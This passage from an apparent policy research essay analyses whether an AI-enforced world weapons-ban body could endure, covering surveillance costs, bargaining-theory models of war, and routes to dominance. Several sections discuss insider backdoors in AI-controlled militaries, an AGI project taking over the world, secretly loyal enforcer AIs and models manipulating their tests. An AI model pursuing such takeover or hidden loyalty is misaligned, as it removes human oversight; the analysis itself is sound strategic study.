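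The authors offer no way for the body to withstand alien civilisations, which might be stronger than it when the two first met. But the models they cite suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. Aliens therefore matter for the claim about trillions of years but hardly for the claim about millions. The authors also mention a prediction that in about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that travellers could reach only a few dozen nearby galaxies. If the body controlled its own cluster by then, outsiders could no longer interfere with it.

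Their main uncertainty about outside attack is cybersecurity. If power is centralised enough, some hacks that a decentralised world would get through might cause trouble worldwide. They don't estimate how likely this is, which seems a serious gap. Spreading copies around the world protects against earthquakes, but an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them within minutes, just as every copy of a judge could fall for the same bad argument. Using different software in different regions would help, but there would be more designs to align.

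The attacker could also be someone who helped build the system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors (secret ways into a system) and hidden instructions from insiders among the ways someone could seize an AI-controlled military. Every government that signed the weapons ban would presumably want its own engineers to examine the body's code. Their inspections would help catch backdoors, but each government would also learn where the weak points were.

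### Could it afford to watch everyone?

The authors rely on surveillance to guard against revolt and secret weapons. In their extreme version, each person has a loyal AI system watching them all the time. They think stability would require much less, but they use this case to argue that the body could carry out as much surveillance as it needed.

They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting eight A100s, AI chips made by Nvidia. Together, eight of these chips probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. For 8 billion people, the bill would be

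$10 × 8,760 hours × 8 billion ≈ $700 trillion a year

World output was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so watching everyone would have cost about seven times that. The claim that surveillance is affordable therefore depends on cheaper computing and economic growth, and the paper appeals to both. According to the figures it cites, the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. For surveillance to cost 1% of 2022 output, that price would have to fall 700-fold, which would take about 37 years at the slow rate and 12 at the fast one. If the economy also grew tenfold, getting the cost down to 1% of output would take about 24 or 7 years.

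Prices from late 2026 allow a check on the first few years. The H100, a later Nvidia chip than the A100, does about three times as much work. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals put its price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The newer B200 does the work of about seven A100s and cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

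| What the body rents for each person | Cost per person per hour | Cost per year for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10.00 | $700 trillion |
| The same computing power in H100s, actual rentals, October 2026 | $7.30 | $510 trillion |
| The same computing power in H100s, advertised price, October 2026 | $9.40 | $660 trillion |
| The same computing power in B200s, November 2026 | $10.90 | $760 trillion |
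| A single H100, actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 trillion |

Even one H100 per person, near the bottom of the intended range, would cost more than the world produces in a year. At the slow rate of a 6-fold fall per decade, the price should have halved in four years. It fell by about a quarter on the most favourable comparison, and not at all on the B200.

A shortage of chips has pushed up rents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents have risen 160% since January and that even six-year-old A100s cost more than at the start of the year. High rents reflect what customers will pay and don't mean that chips have become harder to make. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips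 sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. So the 2026 prices are a reason to doubt that surveillance will soon be cheap, but only weak evidence about its cost decades from now.

There may also be enough chips sooner than the price suggests. A 2022 estimate was that the world had only enough for a few million brain-sized models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. The frontier-model range would be enough to watch between 0.4% and 2% of humanity, if the chips were used for nothing else.

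A cruder monitoring system would be far cheaper. The Patel essay estimates the cost of monitoring the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States with a cheap open model that looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. At about 1,000 tokens (the units of data that such models process) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, a year of monitoring costs about $315 per camera, or about $30 billion in all. One such feed for each of 8 billion people would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, around 2% of world output. If the cheap model passed one scene in a thousand to a brain-sized system at the October rental price, that would add about $0.5 trillion.

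Crude surveillance of everyone therefore already looks nearly affordable, if we exclude the cost of the cameras. But a frame every ten seconds might show someone loading barrels onto a lorry and still miss what a chemist was designing on a screen.

Besides people, the body would have to watch any AI systems it did not trust, and AI systems are expected to far outnumber humans. If watching a system takes as much computing as running it, the body would need at least half of the world's computing power. It would also have to keep up with the best AI, or forbid it, because a watcher may not understand what a much more capable system is doing.

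Cost may have limited surveillance in democracies in some of the ways people expect the law to. The Patel essay points out that American agencies can already buy much personal data without a warrant, but have never had the staff to go through it all. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), reporting on a dispute in which Anthropic wanted to bar its AI from mass domestic surveillance, notes that few laws limit what the US government can do with AI. Cheap surveillance could therefore arrive without any world body, and founders who wanted to limit it would have to write the limit into the body's purpose.

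### A less intrusive alternative

The paper argues that the body could probably manage with much less, though it calls this part of the argument more speculative. The body might need to prevent only extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised travel to parts of space it does not yet govern. Some of its essential services could come from AI systems that were not perfectly loyal, as long as it supervised them or had several suppliers that were unlikely to fail at the same time.

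The dominant body also wouldn't usually need to censor ideas, since ideas could not turn its loyal staff against it. The paper allows two exceptions. The body's AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, or the body might rely on a limited type of AI and have to stop anyone from developing a better one.

Much depends on how easy dangerous weapons are to hide. An army large enough to hold off the body would be easy to see, but a weapon for worldwide destruction might not be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. If such weapons become easy to make, preventing them might take extensive surveillance. The paper's reply is that any civilisation that wanted to survive would need this surveillance, with or without lock-in. That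 is fair, but it doesn't help the weapons-ban body, whose whole purpose is to find those weapons.

The body could still focus on the people who have the skills and equipment. At the October rental price, using a human brain's worth of computing to watch each person would cost about $5 trillion a year for one person in a hundred, or about $0.5 trillion for one in a thousand. A government might accept this more readily than universal surveillance, as long as the list of dangerous skills stayed short.

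### Agreement is only one way to become dominant

The argument so far does not depend on how the body got its superiority. The third part of the claim is only that such an institution could last if most of the world's powers founded and armed it. This makes their agreement sufficient but leaves open whether it is necessary.

The objection about peace therefore counts against only one route to dominance, agreement among the great powers. Even without agreement, a conqueror or the first project to build AGI might gain the same superiority. Neither would found an international institution in the ordinary sense, because the other states would have had no say in its purpose. So even if the objection is right about international institutions, a dominant body could still emerge.

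### Consent

A body founded by consent becomes dominant because states hand over their own power to it or give that power up. It starts with most of the world's industry on its side and without defeated enemies. Very different governments must also be able to accept its purpose, which probably favours narrow aims such as a weapons ban.

Consent depends on peace more than any other route does, because the great powers must keep trusting one another throughout the founding, which could take decades if they disarm in stages. They may also reject a deal that would leave all of them better off, because none can bind itself to keep it.

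Once the body was dominant, it could stop its founders from fighting, so the need for trust would largely end. If it covered the whole world, it would also have no outside rivals, which are a common cause of collapse. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, and Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier people elsewhere.

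### Conquest

Nuclear weapons have made it close to impossible for one great power to conquer another, because the loser could destroy the winner's cities in reply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how new technology might change this. A state with highly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, even if some enemy missiles survived. Rivals who saw such a defence coming would be under pressure to attack before it was ready.

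Industrial growth could also upset the balance of power. If AI and robots can do nearly all skilled work, factories can build more factories without waiting for human labour, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. If two countries start with equal output, and one doubles it every year while the other takes two years, the first will produce 32 times as much after a decade. It might then be able to get its way by threats alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian states could have an edge, because they can hold down consumption to invest more and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

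Conquest is possible without prior peace between rivals, but the winner has to stay united and its industry has to survive the war. A victor that had the only remaining army but had lost its chip factories might be unable to produce the loyal AI systems it would need to stay in power. The rival also has to stay passive while the conqueror prepares, and it would have strong reasons not to. A country that fell behind slowly might delay acting until it was too late, but one that expected to lose its deterrent next year might attack before then.

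A conqueror could still enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but the ban might not apply to the conqueror.

### A lead in AI

The third route starts with a research project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. It is a short note, published in January as work in progress.

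The argument is that if alignment is achievable, whoever builds AGI has to decide what to align it to, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word. The board would then control how the project's AI systems behave, including any later systems they build. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. Unless others acted fast, the project would have what the note calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

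With that lead, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative and lists outcomes in which nothing like this happens, such as one where bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

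Whether the project would get this far depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays fast, and how much of it the project can achieve without outsiders. Forethought thinks current evidence cannot rule out high values for all three. That makes the scenario worth planning for but not necessarily likely, and it needs all three at once. If progress ran at ten times its historical pace, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of ordinary progress, which is perhaps not enough to disarm a nuclear power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 but did not gain control over the rest of the world.

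Concentration seems the most doubtful of the three. Better software alone doesn't produce an army, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that industrial growth would begin fairly gradually, because humans would have to help build the first advanced robots. New high-tech factories now take one to three years to build. Rivals would probably notice the construction, and the project would meanwhile need chips, machines and materials from other countries. A superintelligent adviser might find ways around these limits through persuasion or sabotage, but the argument would then depend on abilities that are hard to assess in advance.

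How easily others can check a leading project depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do this to a government project, but other countries could gain access to its model weights, the files that contain the trained AI, by threatening war or withholding essential parts for making chips. A consortium of governments would be harder to check, because it would have more military strength and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

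Even so, Forethought argues that the possibility of world government makes a consortium more desirable, because the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. It favours a coalition of democracies over a project open to every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up as much power as global democratic control would require. These points follow from one scenario, and Forethought does not present them as its overall advice. Its researchers have also drafted a treaty for such a project.

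Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, because it argues that AGI could help people design a better permanent government. This fits poorly with the rest of the scenario. If the project became dominant, the excluded countries could not force it to renegotiate, and its members could do so only if each kept some control over the AI systems. A coalition without China would also lack the consent of a great power, so it would have to rely on its lead to make China comply.

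A project that becomes dominant through a lead in AI needs other states to leave it alone until it is too strong to stop, but unlike a body founded by consent, it does not need them to trust it or hand over their weapons. If *r* is the chance per year of an attack or another breakdown and *t* is the number of years a body takes to become dominant, its chance of succeeding is exp(−*rt*). For illustration, a founding by consent that takes 20 years at a 2% annual risk and a race that takes two years at a 20% annual risk both have a chance of exp(−0.4), or 67%.

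The race is shorter but probably more dangerous each year. Forethought expects that countries outside the project might steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes if they thought the project would soon rule them. It therefore recommends offering them large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. These offers could lower *r*, but the countries would have to trust the project to keep its promises even though it will soon be strong enough to break them.

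## Bargaining models: why rival powers may refuse to agree

A leading AI project faces what political scientists call a commitment problem if it promises to respect other countries but will soon be strong enough to break that promise. Both sides might prefer the promised arrangement to war, yet the deal fails because the project cannot bind itself to keep it later. The founders of the weapons-ban body would face the same problem, since every great power would have to disarm relying on promises about what the others, and the body itself, would do afterwards. Mathematical models of bargaining can show when such promises break down and what might repair them.

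### Why rivals usually have something to agree on

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly to both sides. Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory or influence over what the weapons-ban body may do. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and the war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to fighting.

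This range still exists when one side is much stronger. If A would win nine times out of ten, the range moves to between 0.8 and 1. Any deal in that range is bad for B, but B still prefers it to a war it would probably lose. The model assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, though Fearon thought Hitler might have been an exception.

The result counts against a simple version of the objection about peace. Rivalry and the lack of a higher authority do not alone explain why great powers would reject an institution that left all of them better off, so some other obstacle must also prevent the deal.

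### Secrets and bluffing

Leaders know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. If A and B each put their own chance of victory at 0.7, each demands at least 0.6, and no split can satisfy both. Russia and Japan were in roughly this position in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to persuade Russia to compromise. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing Japan's plans in detail would have helped Russia counter them.

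AGI could create more secrets of this kind, because it is hard to tell how capable a rival's unreleased systems are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

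Better information would not always bring peace, though. Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Fearon also knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness led leaders to lower their estimate of their chances of winning a war. If AI let each side see exactly how strong the other was, it would remove one cause of war, but it might also show one side that it would do better to attack soon.

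### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some stakes seem impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Final command of the weapons-ban body might look similar, since only one authority can make the final decision. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war, but doubted that they often do.

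Powell showed that a better deal than war exists even when the prize can't be divided. If the two sides tossed a coin for the whole prize, each would expect 0.5, compared with 0.4 from a war with the same odds. But the loser could reject the result and fight anyway, so indivisibility is another commitment problem.

Promises also fail when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first but only 0.35 if B did. After allowing for the costs of war, each side needs at least 0.55 of what is in dispute to refrain from attacking, and together that makes 1.10, more than there is to share. Fearon compared such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but dare not turn their backs. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later. Fearon doubted that this fear often causes wars by itself, since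 European leaders had lived in peace for years before 1914 with the weapons that they later thought favoured the attacker. A founding period would be less familiar, because the advantage of striking first could change every month as the signatories disarmed.

A concession can also weaken the side that makes it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. A war with heavy losses followed. For a great power, handing its missiles to the weapons-ban body would be a much larger concession of the same kind.

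### A rising power over ten periods

Now suppose the dispute lasts ten periods, with a new prize of 1 in each. The winner of a war keeps all the remaining prizes, and the damage reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on. A is about to build AGI, so its chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first period.

If B attacks at once, it expects 0.4 in each period, or 4 in all. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. From the second period on, a war is worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A can take everything without provoking one. B therefore gets at most 1 by waiting, so it attacks. An enforceable even split would give each side 5, whereas the war gives each only 4. A would gladly promise to share the later prizes, but B has no reason to believe the promise.

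In Fearon's account, a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may do this even if it does not think the rising power is aggressive or will ever invade. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a general war partly because they expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger.

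A might offer B more, but after the first period A could get 0.8 a period by fighting, so it could not credibly promise to accept less. That leaves B at most 0.2 in each of the nine later periods, so waiting is worth no more than 2.8 to B. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

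The same calculation for other lengths of time shows why permanence makes the problem worse:

| Periods | B attacks at once | B waits and A takes all it can | B waits and A is as generous as it can credibly be | Enforceable even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 1 | 20.8 | 50 |

With more than four periods, B attacks however generous A is. War damage does not have to be permanent for B to attack. If a war instead reduced each side's payoff by 1 only once, B would expect 49 from attacking over 100 periods and at most 11.9 from waiting.

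In this model, a far-sighted B goes to war over the 99 later prizes, while a short-sighted B keeps the peace because it cares mostly about the first. This runs against the common assumption that governments with a longer view would cooperate more easily. Governments creating a body meant to last for a million years are asked to take the longest possible view of who will control it. A longer horizon also raises each side's gain from an enforceable agreement, from 1 over ten periods to 10 over a hundred, but neither side can collect that gain unless something enforces the agreement.

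### What would make B wait

Speed matters a great deal in this example. If A's odds rose by only 0.1 a period, reaching 0.9 in the fifth, a generous A could credibly offer B as much as 5.1, and B would wait. But if A used all its leverage at each stage, B would expect only 3.7 and would still attack. Rapid AI progress would therefore be dangerous even if it gave the leader no more power in the end than slow progress would.

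A could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon noted that this can be in a rising state's interest, and that European powers used to let their rivals make compensating gains for similar reasons. If A shared enough of its AI to keep its odds at 0.56, B would get at least 4.06 by waiting, whatever A demanded later. A could still get 5.94, compared with 4 from a war. The weapons-ban body would be an extreme version of this remedy, because all the great powers would transfer their strength to it instead of to one another.

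In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether AGI would shift the odds in this way at all. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons than the United States, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon argues that AGI would not change this, because nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions and the defender would have many ways to respond. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. In terms of the example, nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses from war. If those losses were 0.45 a period, B would expect only 0.5 from attacking and would wait.

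This seems right about conquest, at least while both sides keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack. It is less reassuring if leaders believe otherwise, because, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection, stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, whatever it can actually do. The attack could also be non-nuclear. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If B expected to lose little from such an attack, it would have much less reason to wait.

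*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That would help if those nations were afraid because they were unsure of American intentions. In the ten-period example, however, B understands A's intentions perfectly and attacks because A's incentives will change, so a statement of good intentions isn't enough. To prevent the attack, A has to give up the ability to exploit its lead or put that ability under someone else's control.

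A country's rulers may also refuse a deal that would benefit its people. Powell modelled a country with two rival factions, in which the one in power must give the other at least a minimum share of the country's resources to prevent a coup or civil war. Suppose that two countries are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, and that whoever rules the first country keeps 90% of what it gets. If its rulers have a 90% chance of staying in power after a victory but only a 50% chance after signing a deal, they will demand at least about 0.66 of the prize, but the other country would rather fight than give them more than 0.6. Leaders who depend on their armies to stay in office might likewise see disarmament as a threat to their hold on power.

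Armed peace is also expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If each side receives 0.5 a period but spends 0.15 of it on deterrence, peace is worth only 0.35 to each, less than the 0.4 each could expect from a war that eliminated its rival. A trusted common body would let both disarm and keep the full 0.5. Expensive arms races therefore strengthen both the case for an institution and the temptation to go to war.

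### Could AI make the promises binding?

A and B have no one to enforce the even split. Citizens can rely on contracts with strangers because the state will punish whoever breaks them, but great powers have no such enforcer. The jointly designed AI that Forethought suggested could fill this role. People have also discussed such systems as "treaty bots".

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the idea and credits it to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The title refers to the fear between a rising and a declining power. The essay argues that AI systems that control weapons could plausibly offer strong guarantees that they will follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. This would require AI systems that can construct a deal and that people trust to carry it out.

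*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a more modest arrangement in which each state keeps its own AI agents, which follow its instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. If A's army and economy depended on such agents, A could not easily use its growing strength to overturn the even split. But A would still own the agents and might be able to retrain or replace them. The article states that the scheme depends on solving technical, legal and political problems. Even if it worked perfectly, it would bind each state's agents to a treaty without creating a dominant institution.

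Much depends on who builds the enforcer. If A builds it, B will suspect that it is secretly loyal to A. Joint training would let both sides watch the process, but a side that knew more about AI or supplied most of the chips and data could use that advantage to sabotage the result. A neutral country would have less reason to cheat, but a great power could bribe or threaten it more easily, and it might not be able to build a system good enough to restrain the two leaders. Joint training seems the most promising option, provided that each side has enough expertise to notice when the other is cheating.

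Each side must then check the finished system's goals. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights is not enough to show how it will behave, and that every method of checking must itself be verified. But it argues that states need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative.

In the ten-period example, an honest enforcer gives B 5, while one that secretly serves A gives B half of the first prize and nothing afterwards. Since B can get 4 by attacking, it should sign only if it is at least 78% sure that the enforcer is honest. With a hundred periods, the threshold is 80%. If B's nuclear weapons would let it keep 0.45 a period without any deal, and it had to give them up when it signed, it would need to be 89% sure in the ten-period case. The states with the most secure deterrents, whose consent matters most, would therefore demand the strongest evidence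 that the enforcer is honest.

These standards are not impossible to meet, but each government would need that much confidence in a system its rival had helped build, and today's developers cannot fully check systems they built alone. Checking could also expose secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is unusually hard to cover with ordinary arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see both economic and military secrets.

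*Freeing Thucydides* expects leaders to trust their AI systems partly out of habit. By the time leaders have to decide, AI systems may already run much of their economies and armed forces. The deal would then be recommended by systems that leaders rely on every day. This makes agreement easier to imagine, but a flaw shared by both countries' systems could mislead both leaders at once.

During the founding period, the enforcer cannot yet protect anyone. The two sides could hold the enforcer's weights in joint custody, so that neither could run or alter it alone. They could also disarm gradually. In a 1996 model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. They never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, war is certain only if the balance jumps by a large amount. If war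 would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

This is a good argument for founding the body in many small steps. It also implies that the hardest step would be the one that left a great power's arsenal unable to survive a first strike. Until then, the power might hand over a few missiles at a time without much danger, but at that step its ability to resist could fall from nearly complete to nearly zero. The founders might make this sudden loss easier to accept by having all the powers take the step together, supervised by an enforcer that already worked. They could not remove it entirely, because a body is not dominant while any state can still defy it.

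*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI-driven progress takes off. Before then, neither side knows which of them will lead, so an even split is attractive to both. Once one side is clearly ahead, it will accept an even split only if it fears that the other might attack or catch up. But the AI systems that could enforce such an agreement might not exist until one side is already ahead.

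*Freeing Thucydides* recognises that one side might gain a decisive lead while the others are still building trust. A reader objected that the essay needed to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of someone taking everything. This seems to me the central objection. The essay answers that higher stakes also create pressure to negotiate, but that does not settle whether coordination would improve fast enough.

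The terms that make a deal most likely may be terrible for everyone except the leaders who sign it. The essay warns that if AI systems are personally loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could agree to take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. An enforcer that guaranteed these leaders' positions would remove the obstacle that Powell found in domestic politics and give them a strong reason to sign.

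### Restraint without trust

In 2026, several writers argued for a smaller step, in which the United States and China limit the most dangerous AI development while keeping their armies and their independence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two countries will keep distrusting each other and disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military use. Wagman thinks they need to agree only on avoiding catastrophe, since neither gains from losing control of its AI.

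Under Wagman's proposal, the two governments would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. When the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both would slow or pause some kinds of development. Perfect verification is impossible, so they would try to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that each side would do better by complying.

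Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power and security, reply that a shared danger does not remove the incentive to win. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. Both race because only the winner would gain supremacy, whereas the risk of ruin is shared whoever wins. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether and emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power.

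A small game shows what divides the two camps. Let winning the race be worth 1, losing it 0, and mutual restraint 0.5 to each side. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, whether one country runs it or both do, also carries some chance of a catastrophe worth −1 to everyone. A government then has to decide whether to hold back without knowing what its rival will do:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | How sure a government must be that its rival will hold back |
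|---|---|
| 20% | No level of confidence is enough |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |

If leaders put the danger at 20%, the realists are right, and racing is the better choice even against a trustworthy rival. At 40%, restraint is rational for a government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply, and inspections could provide that much confidence. At 100%, restraint would be the better choice if there was any chance that the rival would hold back too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it.

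So the dispute is partly about what leaders believe, which game theory cannot settle. The Lowy argument wrongly treats a shared risk as one that a rational government can ignore. Joining the race may increase a government's own chance of ruin, and a large enough increase outweighs the benefit of winning. But Martin and Kelly's conclusion also holds only if leaders take the danger seriously and have some reason to expect compliance.

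Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in more detailed models. In a single-round model of the United States and China, cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each side's best policy was to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike made matters worse. Root did find conditions for cooperation when the models included the accumulating risk of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

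A deal also requires a race close enough that both sides fear losing. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are in a race for a powerful military technology. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. An American government that wanted a deal might therefore have to let its lead shrink, which its hawks would resist.

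Even when rivals are closely matched, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models states that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries and then choose, in each period until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. The closer AGI is, the less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose that cheating is worth 3 to a state, that its rival would detect it 80% of the time, and that punishment would reduce the cheating state's payoff by 0.5 a year until AGI arrives. The expected loss is then 0.4 a year, which is enough to deter cheating only while AGI is more than seven and a half years away.

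A longer future helps cooperation in this model, whereas it led to war in the ten-period example, because here the victim of a broken promise can still retaliate. A state that discovers cheating on a limit to AI training can resume its own training if it finds out in time, but a state that has given up its army to a treacherous institution can't fight back. The argument for restraint without trust therefore applies much better to a pact that either side could leave than to a permanent weapons-ban body.

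Such a pact could still help bring the body about. RAND recommends that states develop, well before AGI, ways to make a country's position after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand, because threats of this kind would still work when AGI is close. *Freeing Thucydides* expects small agreements to grow into comprehensive ones. But both governments might prefer to stop at a limited pact if it reduced the danger enough to make a common institution seem unnecessary.

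Even the limited pact looks difficult for now. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an Indian Express column written after the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, argues that competition among companies and among countries prevents either from slowing down. It considers cooperation on warnings about AI incidents much more feasible than cooperation on limiting what AI can do.

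### Is a world state inevitable anyway?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the struggle between states will eventually produce the common authority they now lack. He defined a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Its members would have to settle disputes peacefully, treat a threat to one as a threat to all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force, but they would not need a single leader or army.

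Wendt argues that people and groups who are denied recognition as equals keep struggling for it, and that competition between states makes this denial more dangerous by making weapons and wars more destructive. He describes five stages, each arising from the instability of the one before: a system of states with no common rules, a society of states that accept one another's sovereignty, a world society in which they stop fighting, collective security and finally a world state. Setbacks are possible, but in his account only the last stage is stable, because only a world state gives everyone secure recognition.

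Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's theory of an inevitable world state leaves too little room for choice. Wendt was best known for arguing that the lack of a world government has no fixed consequences, since states decide through their own ideas and dealings whether to be enemies or friends. Shannon thought the theory contradicted that argument, and that states might choose to stop at some earlier stage. Wendt answered that people's choices can affect when and how a world state arises even if it is inevitable.

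An older realist objection concerns the transition to world government. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that a central authority would need great power to protect strong states from one another, and that the more powerful it was, the harder states would fight to control it. The prospect of a world government would then lead them to prepare for a world civil war. This is the founding-period problem again, and Wendt's argument includes no enforcer that could solve it.

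Fearon's model also casts doubt on one of Wendt's two pressures. More destructive weapons make war worse for both sides, which widens the range of deals that rivals prefer to fighting. Nuclear powers may therefore be able to coexist for a very long time without a common authority. Extinction or permanent conquest could also end the process before it reaches Wendt's last stage.

Wendt thought that a world empire founded on conquest would be unstable, because the people it dominated would go on struggling for recognition. But their struggle matters only if they can cause trouble for their rulers. A dominant institution with loyal AI soldiers and cheap surveillance could ignore them indefinitely, so the pressure that Wendt expected to lead to a fair world state might never have any effect.

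## Historical records: how long institutions last

Nearly all empires have ended, which gives some support to Wendt's view that they are unstable. Records of past institutions show how often bodies run by people fail, and so how much better an AI-run weapons-ban body would have to do. They also suggest why those bodies ended, which helps us judge whether AI could prevent similar failures.

The usual measure of how long institutions last is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a surviving institution will end. If the rate is a constant *h*, half of all institutions are gone after about 0.69/*h* years. At 1% a year, half are gone after 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be about 0.00007% a year, or one in 1.4 million.

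### International organisations

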